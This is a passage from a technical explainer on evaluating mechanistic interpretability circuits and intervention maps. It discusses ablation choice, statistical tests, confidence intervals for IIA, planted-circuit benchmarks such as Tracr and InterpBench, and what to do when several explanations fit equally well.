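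The choice of replacement values also affects the result. For a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, Miller and colleagues found that accuracy fell to zero when they replaced averages with activations from other prompts. An average removes information, whereas an activation from another prompt can push the network towards a different sport. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For example, zero ablation of an IOI circuit also tests the mechanism that makes the network output a name, while averaging over similar sentences leaves that mechanism's effect in place. An evaluator therefore has to choose the ablation to fit the claim, before seeing the scores.

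### Deciding what counts as passing

A score of 87% is hard to judge without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests for three ideal properties of a circuit. *Equivalence* means that the circuit does the task about as well as the full network. *Independence* here means that the output of the network without the circuit is statistically unrelated to the full network's output. *Minimality* means that the circuit has no superfluous connections.

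To test minimality, the researchers estimated how much the score changes when they remove a connection that doesn't matter. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new connections, and measured the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times. Removing a connection from the original circuit should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals did.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
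|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ranges of years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, or 50% of those in the year circuit, would not make that circuit less faithful. Someone who edited one of these connections would be relying on a part of the map that the published faithfulness score doesn't support.

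Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to show with 95% confidence that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. The IOI and year circuits passed this test even when the random circuits had 90% of the network's connections. They are clearly not random, but this is a weak test, as it was for optimised masks.

Removing the circuit was a poor test on its own. For IOI and the year task, replacing the circuit's signals with values from another prompt did more damage than replacing the whole network's. A plausible reason is that replacing everything yields a coherent run on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. Zero ablation didn't produce this result.

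These tests are more reliable for rejecting a circuit than for approving one. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no clear violation, which can also happen when there are too few data to reveal one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that occurs.

### A confidence interval for an IIA score

Asiaee tested reduced versions of a digit classifier with 5,000 interchange interventions each. One version kept half the units in a layer, and each intervention swapped about half of the kept units. This version's IIA was 68.9% (95% confidence interval 64.3% to 73.5%).

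If Asiaee had fixed the number of interventions in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a narrower interval, 1.9 points either way instead of 4.6. The wider interval remains valid even if the evaluator looks at the results after every intervention and stops at any point. People often stop testing when a score looks good, which makes the narrower interval too optimistic.

A *betting* method gives the same protection with fewer runs. For each possible value of the true score, it starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next results will lie above or below that value. If the value is correct, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method rules out any value whose capital reaches 20, with 95% confidence. When swaps exchanged only a tenth of the units, the same reduced classifier had an IIA of 99.0%. The betting method needed 64 interventions to establish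 that the IIA was at least 90%, and the Hoeffding method needed 1,141.

The gap between 68.9% and 99.0% shows how much the swap probability can matter for a single map. A confidence interval can't determine which probability is appropriate, so a report should give results for both mild and severe edits.

Reporting the best of several locations for a variable also requires wider confidence intervals. With 20 locations, calculating each interval at 99.75% confidence instead of 95% keeps the chance that any of them misses its true value to at most 5%. Comparing two maps works best on the same interventions, because the difference between their scores then varies less than the scores themselves.

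### Networks whose mechanism is known

To check whether a test distinguishes correct maps from incorrect ones, researchers need networks whose correct map they already know. Tracr provides such networks by translating a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The two circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests came from Tracr networks. But unlike in trained networks, most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero, and no two concepts share a direction.

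Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 more realistic transformers with planted circuits, most from Tracr programs and one from a simplified IOI circuit. They found that interchange intervention training alone was not enough, because it never edits components outside the planted circuit. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and its output is the sum of three neurons. One neuron, inside the circuit, computes 3x + 2, while the two outside it hold x and −x, which cancel. The output is always correct, and swapping the circuit's neuron always has the expected effect, but swapping either outside neuron alone changes the output.

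Their *strict* version adds a penalty whenever swapping a component outside the circuit changes the answer. They trained the main models until every swap in a validation set, inside or outside the circuit, had the intended result. But an outside component can still contribute a constant, so zero ablation may break a network that passes all these swaps. Which circuit is correct therefore depends on the ablation, even in a network with a planted circuit. Miller and colleagues similarly attribute ACDC's poor results on the two tiny transformers mentioned earlier to Conmy and colleagues using one ablation to define the true circuits and another to search for them.

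Gupta and colleagues tested how realistic their networks were by ablating the components that ACDC had rejected and comparing how much accuracy each model lost. Their networks resembled ordinarily trained ones more closely than Tracr's did. But each network does only one task, so it is unlikely to store many concepts in overlapping directions, and such overlap is one of the main difficulties in language models.

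Rankings of methods don't carry over reliably between benchmarks either. Plain edge attribution patching was among the best methods on MIB but did poorly on InterpBench, where ACDC did well. InterpBench tests whether a method finds the planted components, while most of MIB's scores measure faithfulness. Even so, a method that works on small planted circuits won't necessarily work on a language model.

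Planted circuits are more useful for checking the test itself. An evaluator can run the whole procedure on the true map and on deliberately damaged versions, for example with one component missing or two variables swapped, and count how often each passes. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* did this for a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Across all 24 possible orders, the scrubbed loss was zero for the correct one and rose with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis. If damaged maps of a planted circuit pass, then a pass for a language model's map is little evidence that the map is correct. Even if the damaged maps fail, the evaluator still needs controls on the language model itself, such as the untrained copy described earlier.

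## What to do when several maps pass, or one passes only in part

Several maps of one network can pass the same tests, as the variants of circuit 34 did despite their different connections. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common this is by training networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. They call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria, and they found that none of the usual criteria guaranteed a single explanation.

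### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

*Place-first* methods find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. Because the circuit's components are part of the network, its structure determines where to edit, but not what each activation means. *Algorithm-first* methods, such as distributed alignment search, start with a hypothesised algorithm and look for components where swaps have the effects it predicts. The algorithm's variables have clear meanings, but only experiments can locate them in the network.

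Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. For the place-first search, they ran every possible circuit and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. For the algorithm-first search, they took two algorithms for XOR and tested which groups of neurons could hold each algorithm's intermediate variables with an IIA of 100%.

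| What they counted | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce the behaviour | 85 |
| Readings per circuit, on average | 536 |
| Algorithms that fit, out of two tried | 2 |
| Alignments for those two algorithms | 159 |

They repeated the search on many small networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the place-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced these counts. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also finds many more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and finds that training methods that encourage sparsity only weakly reduce their number.

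These counts overstate the problem for anyone editing the network. In one network, two of the fitting algorithms were "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". They align with the same neurons, and a neuron that separates inputs where "A and B" is true from the rest also encodes its negation, so both maps lead to the same edits.

Other differences do matter. In the same network, one neuron, p, is off only when both inputs are 1, and another, q, is on only when both are 0. A later neuron is on whenever p is on, so it could be read as copying p or as computing "p or q". On ordinary inputs q is never on without p, so the two readings always agree. But if we copy p from a run with both inputs at 1 into a run with both at 0, p turns off while q stays on. The later neuron should then turn off if it copies p and stay on if it computes "p or q", so this swap would rule out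 at least one of the readings.

### Many circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour in larger networks too. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some of them must produce almost the same output vector. If the top answer leads by a clear margin, these circuits also give the same answer. The proof covers only outputs, so it doesn't show whether such circuits respond alike to edits.

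In one study, circuits with different connections largely shared one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D" and later has to continue "A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections found only for one group also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between rare and common tokens. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found two mechanisms.

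In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small using thousands of combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than chance. The most common conclusion (41%) was that the mechanism is mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it is in late layers.

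Much of this disagreement comes from differences in size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 can share at most 0.1% of the combined connections with one of 10,000. But even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed on whether the mechanism was mainly in early, middle or late layers. The choice of evaluation metric affected the conclusions most, while using different prompts made almost no difference. This may explain the contrast with the copying task, where Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but not the method.

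Neither low overlap nor equal scores shows whether two circuits represent the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues recommend running each circuit on the inputs used to find the others. The test must keep only the connections each circuit selected. When they kept every connection leaving a selected component, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which hid the differences between circuits.

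### Two maps that recommend different edits

Suppose a language model has a neuron u that encodes which country a city is in, and a later neuron v that computes the language from u. One map places the variable "language" at u, and another places it at v. Copying either neuron's value from a prompt about Lyon into "People in Milan speak" changes the answer from Italian to French. Both maps therefore have an IIA of 100% on questions about language.

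Suppose someone wants the model to give French as Milan's language without changing anything else it says about the city. The maps lead to different edits, and asking the model for the capital of Milan's country shows the consequences.

| Edit | Language | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | Italian | Rome |
| Copy u from Lyon | French | Paris |
| Copy v from Lyon | French | Rome |

Only the edit to v does what the person wants. If the goal were to make the model treat Milan as a French city, u would be the right choice.

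### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. The pragmatic one is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They point out that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds in their reply about the subspace illusion.

On the other view, understanding a network means knowing which mechanism it uses, so the criteria must be stricter. Preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough, because many candidates are equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a very different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. They also concede that there may be no way to single out one explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two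 formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

For an intervention map, the pragmatic response seems right, but only if "control" refers to a stated set of edits. Both maps of Milan's language allow control if the only questions are about language. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this precise by treating an explanation as a model that answers a declared set of questions about the network. Whether only one explanation fits then depends on the questions, the explanations allowed and the measure of error.

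Its example is a network in which A and B both copy the input, 0 or 1, and the output is "A or B". With zero ablation, three circuits always give the right output: A alone, B alone, and both. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the network's output to 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both A and B remains, so choosing the smallest circuit would have meant rejecting the right one.

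In general, testing more edits can only reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly. The people who want a unique explanation and the pragmatists can therefore both start by testing more kinds of edit. But a pragmatist can stop once the remaining candidates agree on every edit that anyone plans to make.

### When two explanations count as the same

Some candidates differ only in how they are written. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, the two formulas for XOR with the same neurons are one explanation if the map may swap "true" and "false". The definition depends on which maps are allowed, because with no restriction, almost any network would implement any explanation of the same behaviour,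 by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

Nobody can list all the networks that implement an explanation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They alter parts of a model that lie outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then measure how well a linear map can translate between two models' activations. In each of n rounds, they check for both models whether the model is closer to an altered version of itself than to the other model. If s counts how often this is so, the score is

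congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models use the same mechanism, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that judge whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorting networks averaged 0.01 with counting networks. On IOI, earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. The average congruity between the two families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

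A high score could justify studying a small model in place of a large one, but it doesn't show which of their components correspond. Using the method also requires knowing which components lie outside each circuit, which may be the point in dispute. Models can also be linearly similar but differ in mechanism, as in the earlier example of two bridged models that add different pairs of numbers first.

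### Finding the inputs on which a map works

A map with a middling IIA may work well on some inputs and fail on others, as the results for (A and B) or C showed. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, by Li and colleagues, presents a general method for finding the inputs on which a map works.

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap reflects on the map.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for instance with distributed alignment search.
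3. Swap activations between all pairs of inputs, and link two inputs if the swaps work in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They applied this to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled one of the containers. They hypothesized that the model uses the relevant statement's position to find the answer. When they copied the last token's activations at layer 15, only 24% of pairs were linked. The well-explained group was mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the other group was mostly questions about the six in between.

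Li and colleagues then used the classifier to sort new prompts. IIA in the well-explained group was 90% when the classifier used only the statement's position, and 98% when it used sparse autoencoder features. These figures are more informative than the original group's score, because the search selected that group for its high agreement. The swaps must also change the output, unlike swaps within the English-speaking or Spanish-speaking groups of cities described earlier. A map that works only within such groups can't be used to change a city's language.

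The groups can also show that the algorithm is missing a variable. In the network for (A and B) or C, the alignment for the final answer worked well within each of two groups but badly between them. "A and B" was false throughout one group and true throughout the other, so Li and colleagues added it as a variable and found a location for it in the network with nearly perfect IIA. When they repeated the procedure on an earlier, less accurate alignment for that variable, they found A as a separate part. This supported (A and B) or C over the equivalent formula (A or C) and (B or C). Li and colleagues caution that the method still needs a candidate algorithm to start from, and that large groups may be harder to find when several variables interact.

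### Combining several algorithms

Inputs that one algorithm fails to explain may fit another. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only their total. Between those layers, no single account of which numbers the network had already added was accurate for all inputs.

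Pîslar and colleagues' *combined causal model* assigns each input to one of several algorithms, which then supplies the intermediate variables for that input. For example, one algorithm could start by adding the first two numbers, and another by adding the last two. Inputs that no algorithm explains well enough go to a trivial model whose only variable is the final answer. This model has a perfect IIA but gives no information about the intermediate steps, so the researchers also report *strength*, the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

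To build the combination, they choose a minimum IIA and, for each algorithm, gather inputs until adding another would push the IIA below that minimum. They assign the largest group to its algorithm, then repeat the search on the remaining inputs. They also tried this on a second task, in which the network evaluates short logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. With a required IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a required IIA of 80%, every algorithm covered all the inputs by itself. Reporting only the IIA or only the coverage could therefore make any of these maps look excellent.

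The IIA of a combination counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same algorithm. If 48 of the 64 inputs fell into two groups of 24, half of all ordered pairs among those 48 would go untested. The groups are also derived from the swaps, and Pîslar and colleagues give no rule for assigning a new input. With 64 or 1,000 possible inputs, one can list them all, but in a language model the map-maker would need something like Li and colleagues' classifier to know which algorithm applies before making an edit.

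### A procedure for choosing

When several candidates pass, or one passes only in part, the map-maker can proceed as follows.

1. **Translate the planned edit with each candidate.** If all of them give the same change to the same components and predict the same result, the choice between them makes no difference to this edit. The edit still needs a test in the full network.

2. **Look for an edit that separates the candidates.** Running the proxies is usually cheap, so one can search for swaps on which they disagree before running the full network. If two candidates disagree on 1% of swaps, 100 random swaps have a 37% chance of including none of these. Questions about other tasks are also worth trying, like the one about Milan's capital. In a large network nobody knows in advance which kind of edit will separate the candidates, so a failed search is weak evidence that they are equivalent.

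3. **Narrow the claim if the best candidate fails on some inputs.** The narrower claim needs a rule that identifies the right inputs before the edit, a test on new inputs, and figures for both coverage and IIA. It should also say whether swaps between groups work. If the remaining inputs follow another algorithm, a combined model can cover them.

4. **Report the set if several candidates remain.** The report should describe what they share, where they differ and which edits would give different results. An editor can then prefer edits on which all the candidates agree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends checking whether a circuit survives new random starts and different ways of breaking ties during pruning. Its example, an explanation of a toy IOI circuit, met most of the other criteria but lacked both of these checks, so the circuit might be one of several that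 fit equally well.
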